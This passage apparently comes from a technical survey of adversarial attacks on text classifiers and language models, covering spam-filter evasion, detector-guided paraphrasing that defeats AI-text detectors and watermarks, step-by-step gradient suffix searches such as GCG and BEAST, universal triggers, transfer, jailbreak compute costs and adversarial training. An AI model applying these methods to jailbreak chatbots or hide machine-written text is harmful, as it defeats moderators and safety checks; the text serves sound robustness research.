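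Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern. On short film reviews, plain greedy search fooled BERT 20.6% of the time with replacements from word vectors under a strict similarity threshold, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. With the word-vector replacements, success rates ranged only from 17.0% to 21.8% across all the search methods they tried.

The stricter figures may understate what an attacker can do, because a similarity threshold also blocks some harmless replacements and spammers can work under looser constraints. But many published attacks fail even a loose test of meaning. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated several and found that most fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

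Attacks on characters can also break the links in a message, which makes spam useless to the spammer even if it passes the filter. In tests described in *ReinforceBug* (2021), TextBugger altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a collection of Twitter texts.

An attack's misspellings may also look unlike those people use. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) compared TextBugger's variants of offensive words with real comments. For more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of the variants appeared in 34 million online news comments, but for the five most common offensive words, at least 50 Reddit users had used 51.6% of the variants. A moderator could therefore recognise many of the artificial variants as tampering.

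### Paraphrasing machine-written text

Like a spammer, someone hiding machine-written text can ask a language model to rewrite it without knowing anything about the detector. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with paraphrasing guided by a detector.

The paraphraser, the open model Llama 3 8B, writes one token at a time. At each step it proposes up to 50 likely next tokens. A guiding detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the attack keeps the candidate whose text the detector rates as most human. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice.

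Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts. Two look for watermarks, which are statistical patterns built into a language model's word choices. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught. The guiding detector in the last column was OpenAI-RoBERTa-Large, a classifier trained to recognise text from GPT-2.

| Detector | No paraphrase | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
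|---|---|---|---|
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI-RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI-RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Plain paraphrasing removed much of the watermarks but had little effect on Fast-DetectGPT, and RADAR detected slightly more texts than before. Guided paraphrasing lowered detection in every case. Five of the detectors caught fewer than one text in three even without an attack, so the results for MAGE and the watermarks are the most informative. MAGE's high starting rate may be partly because the test texts came from the collection its developers built to train it.

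Most of the effect carried over to detectors that weren't used in the search, so an attacker can use one detector as a surrogate and send no queries to the target. The surrogate has to score up to 15,000 texts for a paraphrase of 300 tokens. The attack works even better when the target itself guides the paraphrase. MAGE caught only 4.5% of the texts when it was used as the guide.

Repeating the plain paraphrase also lowers detection, but less evenly across detectors. After three rounds, detection of the KGW watermark fell to 15.5%, close to the guided result, but MAGE still detected 58.5%. Repetition also reduced quality more than guidance did. GPT-4o rated the paraphrases against the originals on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.75 after one plain round, 4.48 for the guided version and 4.26 after three plain rounds.

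The plain paraphrase is an imperfect random control for the guided search. Ordinary sampling favours the most likely tokens, whereas the guided search often picks less likely ones, and unlikely words alone may make a text look more human. Picking at random from the same 50 candidates would separate that effect from the effect of the detector's guidance.

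## How are adversarial suffixes computed?

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens that an attacker appends to a text and optimises to change the model's output. An attacker with the model's weights usually starts from arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements that should lower the score. The attacker then tests some of these on the classifier, keeps the best one and repeats.

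### Why the gradient is not enough

A transformer represents each input token as a vector called an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which moving the embedding raises the score fastest. With an image, the attacker can take a small step in the opposite direction to lower the score, because a pixel can become slightly darker. In text, only a limited set of vectors correspond to tokens, and the attacker cannot type a point between them. Moving an embedding slightly and rounding it to the nearest token usually gives back the original token.

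Gao and Oates added a universal vector to BERT's embeddings that reduced accuracy on film reviews to roughly chance. Yet about 84% of each token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same, so the change was small compared with the distances between tokens.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested how much the restriction to real tokens matters by steering two small open models towards German, a harmless task. The researchers replaced a 20-token suffix with 20 vectors that could take any value. The vectors succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts for one model and 28 of 30 for the other, outperforming a search over real tokens.

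### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank possible swaps. Let *L* be the loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. If token *a* has the embedding **e**_a and token *b* has the embedding **e**_b, then replacing *a* with *b* changes the loss by about

(**e**_b − **e**_a) · ∇*L*

where ∇*L* is the gradient at the current token. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token. One forward pass (running the classifier) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) give ∇*L* at every position. Each candidate then takes only a little arithmetic, whereas measuring its effect exactly would take another forward pass.

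In an invented example, embeddings have two coordinates, *u* and *v*, and the loss is simply the classifier's score:

score = *u*² − 4*u* − *v* + 6.5

The threshold is 2.0, and the text scores 3.5 with the current token at (1, 0). The gradient at that point is (2*u* − 4, −1) = (−2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (1.5, 1) changes the embedding by (0.5, 1), so the estimated change in the score is 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = −2.

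| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | (3, 0) | −4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| *c* | (1.5, 1) | −2 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| *d* | (0, 1) | +1 | +2 | 5.5 |

The estimate ranks *b* first, although *b* does not lower the score at all. The score falls as *u* increases to 2 and then rises again, but the gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. An attacker who trusted the ranking would choose *b* and fail, but running the classifier on the two top-ranked candidates would show that *c* evades it.

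The estimate also assumes that every other token stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack therefore computes a new gradient after each change and uses beam search to find changes that work well together. On a news classifier that reads text character by character, the attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters to cause an error. It was more effective than a search that tried random character changes and kept those that helped. Human readers classified the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7% and 87.5% respectively.

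Whole words were harder to change without altering the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a film review classifier on only 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A suffix avoids this restriction because it leaves the original words unchanged, so the search can consider every token in the vocabulary.

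### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that combines the gradient estimate with exact checks. Its original purpose was to make chatbots answer harmful requests. Howe and colleagues adapted it to classifiers they had built from the open models Pythia and Qwen2.5.

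For a classifier, the loss is −log *p*(target label), where the target is the label the attacker wants. A spammer would use the probability that the message is legitimate. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the text with the current suffix, and compute the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, use the first-order estimate to shortlist the tokens that should lower the loss most.
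3. Draw a batch of single-token changes at random from these shortlists.
4. Run the classifier on each changed text to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the version with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

Howe and colleagues used suffixes of ten tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to change one token in the suffix. Their shortlists of 256 tokens per position reduced these to 2,560, and each round tested 128 of those. The gradient rules out more than 99% of the candidates without a forward pass for each. The exact check guards against misleading estimates like the one for *b*.

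The published GCG algorithm adopts the best of the changes tested in each round, even if the previous suffix had a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one round to the next. This may help the search escape a local minimum. But GCG changes only one token per round, so it can miss a pair of changes that lower the loss only when made together.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests them, but it considers replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues found that considering all positions worked much better for the same number of tests. Two other gradient-based methods never produced the exact target output in their experiments. One of them, GBDA, temporarily treats the choice of tokens as a continuous problem.

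### Building a suffix from likely tokens

Suffixes from GCG tend to be gibberish, because nothing in the loss rewards ordinary language. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, proposed a search called BEAST that needs no gradients and produces more readable text. It builds the suffix from left to right:

1. A language model proposes several likely first tokens, and each becomes the start of a candidate suffix.
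2. For every candidate, the language model samples several likely next tokens.
3. The attack tests each extended candidate on the target and keeps those with the lowest loss.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the suffix reaches its full length, and returns the best suffix found at any length.

This is a beam search like the one for replacing words, except that the candidates grow longer at each step. The detector-guided paraphraser described earlier also builds its text this way, but keeps only one candidate. Using more candidates and samples gives the attack more options, but the extra samples include less likely tokens, which make the text less readable.

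Sadasivan and colleagues attacked chatbots, so they could sample candidate tokens from the target. A classifier outputs labels instead of text, so Howe and colleagues sampled tokens from a separate small language model. At each step they kept seven candidates, sampled seven continuations of each, and tested the resulting 49 texts. They repeated this until the suffix had 25 tokens. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

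GCG can revise any position in the suffix repeatedly, whereas BEAST never changes a token it has kept. A poor early choice in BEAST can therefore limit all later tokens, unless a better candidate remains in the beam. A more readable suffix can still be unnatural. One of Howe and colleagues' published examples starts with ordinary sentences and ends in gibberish.

### One suffix for one text or for many

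Howe and colleagues computed a new suffix for every text. An attacker may instead want a universal suffix, which works on texts that were not used in the search. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) define the goal as minimising the average loss over a collection of texts. The gradient estimate still works if the gradient is averaged over a batch of texts.

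A universal suffix is harder to find because it has to suit all the texts at once. Suppose two texts each have a margin of 1.0. Suffix A lowers their scores by 1.5 and 0.3, suffix B by 0.2 and 1.4, and suffix C by 1.1 and 1.1. Separate searches could use A for the first text and B for the second, but a universal search has to find C. If C did not exist, one of the texts would stay flagged. In general, for *m* texts *t*ᵢ and a suffix *s*,

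min over *s* of (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) ≥ (1/*m*) Σ [min over *s* of *L*(*t*ᵢ, *s*)]

The left side is the average loss with the best shared suffix, and the right side is the average loss when each text has its own best suffix. The shared suffix can do as well as the individual ones, but not better.

Each test also takes more computation, because the attacker has to run the classifier on every text in the batch. Zou and colleagues' multi-text version of GCG reduces this work by starting with one text and adding the next only when the suffix succeeds on all the current ones.

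In return, the attacker can reuse the result. If a search takes effort *U* and the suffix is used on *n* texts, the effort per text is *U*/*n*, and using the suffix on a new text requires no further access to the classifier. People who could not have run the search can use the suffix too. The collection used in the search can also be fairly small. When Gao and Oates computed their universal vector from 10% of the training data for film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.663, almost the same as with 90% (0.662).

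### The first universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues called their universal strings "triggers" and placed them at the front of the text. Their search started with a repeated common word and used the first-order estimate to choose replacement tokens. Testing several candidates per position on the classifier itself greatly improved the results, but using beam search to keep more than one trigger helped little on classification tasks.

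Their first target was a film review classifier based on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They excluded words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could change its correct label. Three added words reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. For positive reviews, one word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

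A single word reduced accuracy even more on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to below 0.2% for both models used in the search. The attack was much less effective on pairs that were already contradictions, where the best five trigger words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 18 percentage points on average.

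Later researchers tried to make triggers less conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports universal triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural triggers, because simple rules can easily detect ungrammatical ones.

### Universal suffixes on a commercial classifier

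Liu and colleagues used a search without gradients to find the universal suffixes that flipped 114 of 264 confident verdicts by Jev. For each of nine datasets, they used the probabilities that Jev returned to find one suffix based on ten documents, then tested it on other documents. For comparison, they also searched for individual suffixes, one document at a time. The table gives the share of verdicts that each kind of suffix flipped in five of the datasets.

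| Dataset | Individual suffixes | Universal suffix, new documents |
|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 65% | 57% |
| News topics | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 63% |
| Patents | 30% | 67% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 57% |

Over all nine datasets, the universal suffixes flipped 43% of verdicts and the individual ones 32%. This is consistent with the inequality above, which compares the best possible suffixes, not the ones a limited search finds. The universal search could try up to 5,000 candidates and the individual search only 2,000, and the individual success rate was still rising when the queries ran out. Averaging over ten documents probably also helped the universal search by evening out the random variation in Jev's answers.

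The universal search tested 5,000 candidates on ten documents, which took 50,000 queries, the same number as 25 individual searches that use their full allowance. At a success rate of 32%, those 25 searches would flip about eight verdicts. A universal suffix that flips the verdict on 43% of new documents would flip eight verdicts after about 19 documents, and every later document would require no queries.

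Several baselines support the conclusion that the suffixes worked because of the search. The search's starting text flipped none of the verdicts in the nine datasets, and neither did a neutral note. Familiar prompt injections, such as direct orders to give a certain answer, also failed in all 10,240 paired tests on emails. These injections are informed perturbations, since they draw on what works against other language models, but they don't draw on Jev's responses. Repeated tries alone probably don't explain the result either, because random edits that ignored Jev's answers flipped none of the verdicts on the three emails mentioned earlier, even with the same query allowance as the full search. That comparison covered only individual suffixes.

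### Direct attacks and transfer

In a direct attack, the attacker searches for a suffix using the classifier they want to evade. In a transfer attack, they search using a different model, then use the resulting suffix against the target. This may require no queries to the target, but it works only if the suffix affects both models in similar ways.

Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two SNLI models to compute triggers, then tested them on a third model with different word embeddings. The trigger "nobody" reduced the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. This is a favourable case for transfer because all three models were trained on the same dataset.

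Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once, then tried them on commercial chatbots. Success rates were highest on two OpenAI models, at up to 84%, and lowest on Anthropic's Claude, at 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models may have been easier targets because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meade, Patel and Reddy that found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models.

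A suffix can overfit to the models used in the search. In Wallace and colleagues' reading comprehension experiments, deleting any token from a trigger made it less effective on the original model. On another model, the best deletions raised one trigger's success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%, although the researchers had to query that model to find them. Searching on several models at once can reduce overfitting, but the attacker must then test every candidate on all of them, and fewer candidates will work on every model.

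Suffixes can also transfer between tasks if one model performs several. Jev answers whatever question a developer sets, so a suffix found with one question may work with another. Liu and colleagues tested each of the nine suffixes on the other eight datasets, which all asked different questions. The suffixes flipped 18% of verdicts on average, less than half the rate on the datasets they were found on. One suffix flipped between 90% and 100% of verdicts on five other datasets, but most pairings of suffix and dataset flipped fewer than 20%. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell in advance which suffix will transfer.

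### Why do these strings work?

For SNLI, the training data explains much of the effect. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than expected by chance. "Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. They then added three other high-ranking words to entailment pairs without any gradient search, and each word reduced one model's accuracy from 89.5% to below 4%.

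An attacker with the training data could therefore have found an effective word by counting, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer compared word frequencies. The search was still useful because it needed only the model to find such words. But word associations explain less about triggers in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words that often appear near the right kind of answer, and the best of these did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone.

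A universal string might also work by giving one answer a fixed bonus, whatever the text, as good words do in a linear filter. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) tested this with learned vectors placed in front of logic problems, which changed language models' judgements of whether an argument was valid. For each main effect on one model, Qwen3.6, the researchers also tried 1,000 random prefixes with vectors of matching length, and these could not account for the effect. Statistical models more complex than a fixed bonus predicted many of Qwen3.6's changed answers, but generally not how strongly it favoured them. The prefix's effect therefore seems to depend on the problem that follows it. Real tokens might behave differently, since these vectors could take any value.

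The effect on Jev depended on particular words in a particular order. When Liu and colleagues altered the suffixes, every version they tried flipped at most 4% of verdicts in total. The suffixes did not appear to work as instructions, since for five of the nine, telling Jev to ignore any instructions in the document did not weaken the effect. The researchers could not trace what happened inside the model because they did not have access to its weights.

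*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that in open chatbots, GCG suffixes dominate the model's attention just before it starts to answer, drawing it away from the user's request. The effect was stronger for more universal suffixes. Encouraging this effect during the search made suffixes more universal, and suppressing it in the model made the attacks less effective, which suggests that the shift in attention helps the attacks succeed. A similar shift could occur in a transformer classifier, but a suffix may be able to change a label without it.

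## How much computation does an attack need?

An attack on one text can take anywhere from one run of the classifier to many thousands. A hundred steps of GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search, need about as much computation as testing 13,100 random suffixes. If more than one random suffix in 13,100 evades the classifier, testing random suffixes until one works takes less computation on average than those hundred steps.

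### Counting operations

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A trillion of them make a TFLOP. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for a transformer with *N* parameters that reads *L* tokens:

forward pass ≈ 2*NL* FLOPs

The factor of 2 arises because the model uses nearly every parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

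For a classifier with 1.3 billion parameters and an email of 500 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.3 TFLOPs. A GCG step with 128 candidates needs 128 forward passes to test them, plus a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Those last two together require as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is about 131 forward passes, or 170 TFLOPs. A processor that sustained 100 TFLOPs per second would finish one step in under two seconds and a hundred steps in about three minutes.

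FLOP counts leave out some practical differences. An attacker can test many random suffixes at the same time, whereas each GCG step depends on the result of the previous one. If the classifier processes text from left to right, the attacker can store its activations for the email and recompute only those for the suffix, which reduces the computation for both methods. If the classifier runs on someone else's servers, the provider runs the forward passes, so the attacker's effort is better measured in queries.

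### When is guessing cheaper than gradient search?

Testing a random suffix takes one forward pass. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average. Guessing therefore takes less computation on average than 100 GCG steps only if *p* is above 1/13,100, or about 0.000076.

| GCG steps needed | Random tries at the same cost | Guessing is cheaper if *p* is above |
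|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 1,310 | 0.076% |
| 100 | 13,100 | 0.0076% |

The table's figures hold only if GCG always succeeds after the given number of steps. If *S* steps succeed on only a share *q* of texts, GCG needs 131*S*/*q* forward passes per success, and guessing takes fewer when *p* is above *q*/(131*S*).

Guessing can take less computation than GCG even when the classifier is not very weak. In the spam experiment described earlier, the results for random suffixes implied a *p* of about 0.16% if all emails were equally easy to flip. At that rate, a success takes 625 tries on average, which is about as much computation as five GCG steps.

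But *p*, the chance that a guess succeeds, has to exceed the break-even point for each text, not just on average. Suppose *p* is 1% for half of the texts and one in a million for the other half. The average *p* is 0.5%, far above the break-even point, yet guessing takes an average of 500,050 tries per text because the hard half needs a million each. If 100 GCG steps always succeed, making up to 500 guesses and then switching to GCG takes an average of about 6,900 forward passes per text, roughly half as many as using GCG from the start.

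### Random and guided suffixes on the same classifiers

Howe and colleagues compared the two approaches on classifiers of many sizes. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), tested random tokens and GCG on one model family and four tasks. The 2025 version added a second model family, two harder tasks and BEAST, which builds a suffix from likely tokens.

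The first family, Pythia, had ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same data in the same way, so differences between them should mostly reflect size and chance. The second family, Qwen2.5, ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Two of the six tasks were to recognise spam and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Two artificial tasks were to check whether two passwords matched and to decide which of two words was longer. The last two were to pick which of two conversations had the more helpful chatbot and which had the more harmless one. Every model exceeded 85% accuracy on the first four tasks, but none reached 75% on the chatbot tasks.

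| Attack | Added tokens | Cost per text, in forward passes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10 | up to 1,280 | Verdicts |
| BEAST | 25 | about 1,200 | Scores |
| GCG, 10 steps | 10 | about 1,310 | Weights |
| GCG, 2 steps | 10 | about 260 | Weights |

The limit of 1,280 random tries matches the number of candidates that GCG tests in ten steps. Howe and colleagues used ten GCG steps for spam, film reviews and passwords, so the two attacks had nearly equal computation on those tasks. On the other three tasks they used only two GCG steps, which gave the random-token attack about five times as much computation as GCG.

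Random tokens flipped fewer than half of every Pythia model's verdicts on spam. In the 2024 version, 30 steps of GCG beat undefended models almost every time. On the two chatbot tasks, however, random tokens flipped more than 90% of some models' verdicts. The models were least accurate on these tasks, so many of their scores probably lay close to the threshold, where a small random shift is enough to flip the verdict. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, called the random attack "really stupid" but said that it worked surprisingly well on some models.

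### How success grows with computation

Success rates followed a fairly regular pattern as the attacker spent more. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation, Howe and colleagues describe it as a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] = *a* log₁₀ κ + *b*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope *a* determines how much extra computation helps, since multiplying κ by ten multiplies the odds by 10^*a*. For the Pythia models on spam, the slope was roughly 1.0 to 1.8 with GCG but only about 0.15 to 0.3 with random tokens.

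For example, two attacks might both start with a 1% success rate but have slopes of 1.5 and 0.25.

| Computation | Success rate, slope 1.5 | Success rate, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 91% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 5.4% |

The low slopes for random tokens also show how much texts differ in how easily they can be flipped. If every text had the same chance *p* of flipping per try, the odds of success after *n* tries would be (1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1. These odds at least double whenever *n* doubles, so the slope would be at least 1. With a slope between 0.15 and 0.3, doubling the number of tries raises the odds by only 11% to 23%. Random tokens must therefore have flipped the easiest texts early and made little progress on the rest, as in the example with an easy half and a hard half. GCG kept making progress because each step improves on an earlier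 suffix.

### Larger models are not reliably harder to evade

The benefit of a larger model to the defender depended on the task and the attack. For GCG on film reviews, the slope fell by about 0.42 for every tenfold increase in the size of the Pythia model, so extra computation gained the attacker less on large models. On spam it fell by only 0.08, and on the word-length task it rose slightly. When Howe and colleagues used BEAST instead of GCG on spam, extra computation helped the attacker more on larger models.

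Gleave said that attack success on spam dropped from around 90% to around 10% across the Pythia models, but he called the effect weak because it took a roughly thousandfold increase in model size. In the 2024 version, the researchers fine-tuned classifiers from slightly different stages of the same model's original training and varied the random starting values of the classification head. These chance differences changed robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size.

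A larger model takes more computation to attack even if it is no more robust, because a forward pass through a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as many operations. The computation the defender needs to classify each text grows by the same factor. To separate this effect from differences in robustness, Howe and colleagues often express an attack's computation as a share of the computation used in the model's original training. Training each Pythia model took about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each of 300 billion tokens. Ten GCG steps on a 500-token text take less than a millionth of that computation, whatever the model's size.

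### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked texts with their correct labels, improved robustness more consistently than model size did. In the 2024 version, a small model trained this way was more robust than a large one trained only on clean data.

In the 2025 version, each round of training had three steps:

1. Attack 200 texts from the training data.
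2. Add the attacked texts to a growing pool, with their correct labels.
3. Train the classifier on 1,000 texts, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are clean.

Howe and colleagues increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG steps during training, because a classifier soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength. They also trained more on recent attacked texts and on those that were hardest to classify. Accuracy on clean texts stayed the same or improved.

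The defender uses most of their computation to run the attack. If every search runs to its full length, attacking 200 texts with 8 steps each takes about 210,000 forward passes. Training on 1,000 texts takes the equivalent of only 3,000, since each text needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take as much computation as three forward passes. By the last round, the attacks take more than 500 times as much computation as the training.

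Howe and colleagues report that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust but used computation less efficiently. In the 2024 version of their paper, for example, eight rounds of training made a model with 17.6 million parameters more robust than four rounds made one with 44.7 million. The smaller model was trained on more than twice as many examples, yet its training used about 9% less computation. Including the computation for the attacks would increase its advantage, because attacking the smaller model for eight rounds took about a fifth less computation than attacking the larger one for four. A larger model is still attractive if attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them by hand.

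The protection carried over to some attacks that the classifier had not seen. Models of every size trained against 64 steps of GCG became more robust to 128 steps. Moving the ten tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through was a harder test. On spam, even the smallest models adapted. On the harmlessness task, larger models adapted better, while the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did not adapt.

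### Training on random tokens

Training on random suffixes, which require no gradients, gave only weak protection against GCG. In the 2025 version, training on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less. The training also took a fair amount of computation, since Howe and colleagues allowed between 1,024 and 2,048 random tries per text, and 2,048 tries take as much as about 16 GCG steps.

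The 2024 version found nearly the opposite. Training on random tokens alone taught models with more than 100 million parameters to resist GCG. The attack's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds against these models, but was still near 70% after ten rounds against smaller ones. However, the 2024 test used 10 GCG steps and the later one used 128, so training on random tokens may protect a large model from a short search but not from a long one.

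Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that larger models learn a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look odd. In 2025, after their results changed, the researchers suspected instead that small models rely on simple cues, so seeing any unexpected suffix helps them, while larger models need more sophisticated examples. They tested neither idea directly. If the first were right, the large models should have been well protected against any strange suffix of that length, but in the later tests they were not.

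### What a slope below 1 means

To compare the two sides' costs, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the computation spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1. If *A* is the attacker's computation per text, *D* is the defender's computation and *s* is the slope, then

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

If the slope were 1, doubling the training computation would double the computation an attack needs. If it were 0.5, a value made up for illustration, the defender would need four times as much training computation to double the attacker's computation, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold. More training would still make attacks harder, but the defender's computation would grow by a larger factor than the attacker's.

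Gleave had described the relationship as proportional in his 2024 talk, a description slightly more favourable to the defender. He added that the defender had to use orders of magnitude more computation than the attacker in either case.

The defender trains the classifier once, while the attacker needs computation for every text, so the slope alone doesn't determine who uses more in total. Suppose adversarial training takes a thousandth of the computation used in the model's original training, and an attack with a 2% success rate takes a ten-millionth of it per text. The attacker needs 50 texts per success on average, which takes five millionths. After 200 successes, the attacker has used as much computation as the defender. An attacker with one important message would never reach that point, but a spammer who had to search separately for every message might.

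### Computation needed to break a chatbot

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attacks needed against ten language models that write answers, so the attacks had to obtain a harmful answer instead of a wrong label. They compared three methods, each with at most ten steps per request. GCG optimised a 20-token suffix. In iterative rewriting, a second language model read the target's last answer and reworded the request. The template attack picked at random from eight fixed ways of presenting a request, such as framing it as role-play or encoding it.

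A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and three of ten requests succeed at the first step. The first point on the curve is 30% at 10 TFLOPs. The other seven requests go on to a second step, which raises the average to 17 TFLOPs. If two of them succeed, the attack's computation to 50% success is 17 TFLOPs per request.

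These are the measured values in TFLOPs, on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests:

| Target | GCG | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
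| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as iterative rewriting and nearly 18 times as much as templates. Within ten steps, it succeeded on 73% of requests, compared with 97% for rewriting and 94% for templates. A longer search would probably have raised GCG's success rate, since ten steps are few for this method; Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128 steps.

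A second measure, average efficiency, divides the area under the curve by the total computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues report it as success per TFLOP, although that formula would give an average success rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the values are 0.0013 for GCG, 0.0136 for rewriting and 0.0230 for templates. Each is close to 0.5 divided by the computation needed to reach 50% success, so here the second measure adds little to the first. It is more useful when an attack never reaches 50%. On the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, neither GCG nor rewriting reached it, but rewriting was seven times as efficient.

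GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much computation, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for additional steps. The computation for templates rose only 2.8-fold, partly because every total includes running the same judge, a language model far larger than the smallest target.

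Safety training could increase the computation needed for one attack and reduce it for another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was harder to break with rewriting and templates but much easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on adversarial prompts in natural language, which do not resemble GCG's suffixes. Averages also obscured large differences between requests. With templates, the computation needed to reach 50% success on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

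The experiment is limited evidence about attacks on classifiers. Attacking a classifier doesn't require a long answer or a judge, which would change the relative amounts of computation. Role-play that gets a chatbot to comply may not make an email look any less like spam. The first step often used the original request or a meaningless suffix, and the researchers counted it as a success if the model complied, so the computation figures include requests that needed no attack.

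The judge may also have counted as successes some answers that were useless to the attacker. In one published example of rewriting, a request about downloading pirated files had become a question about sharing open-source software by the tenth step, and the judge still marked the answer unsafe.

The absolute numbers are uncertain as well. By the formula in *Risk Under Pressure*, a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads the stated 1,800 tokens or more would use at least about 29 TFLOPs per answer. That is more than the 22.8 TFLOPs reported for the entire template attack on Qwen2.5-7B.

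### Search cost, text length and reuse

The size of a perturbation does not determine how much computation it takes to produce. A ten-token suffix from a hundred GCG steps is as long as a random ten-token suffix but takes 13,100 times as much computation. Templates can add whole sentences to a request with no search. An attacker can sometimes trade search effort against length, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did when they used more test messages to find shorter word lists. If length is the attacker's main constraint, an extensive search may be worthwhile even when a longer perturbation that takes little computation would also work.

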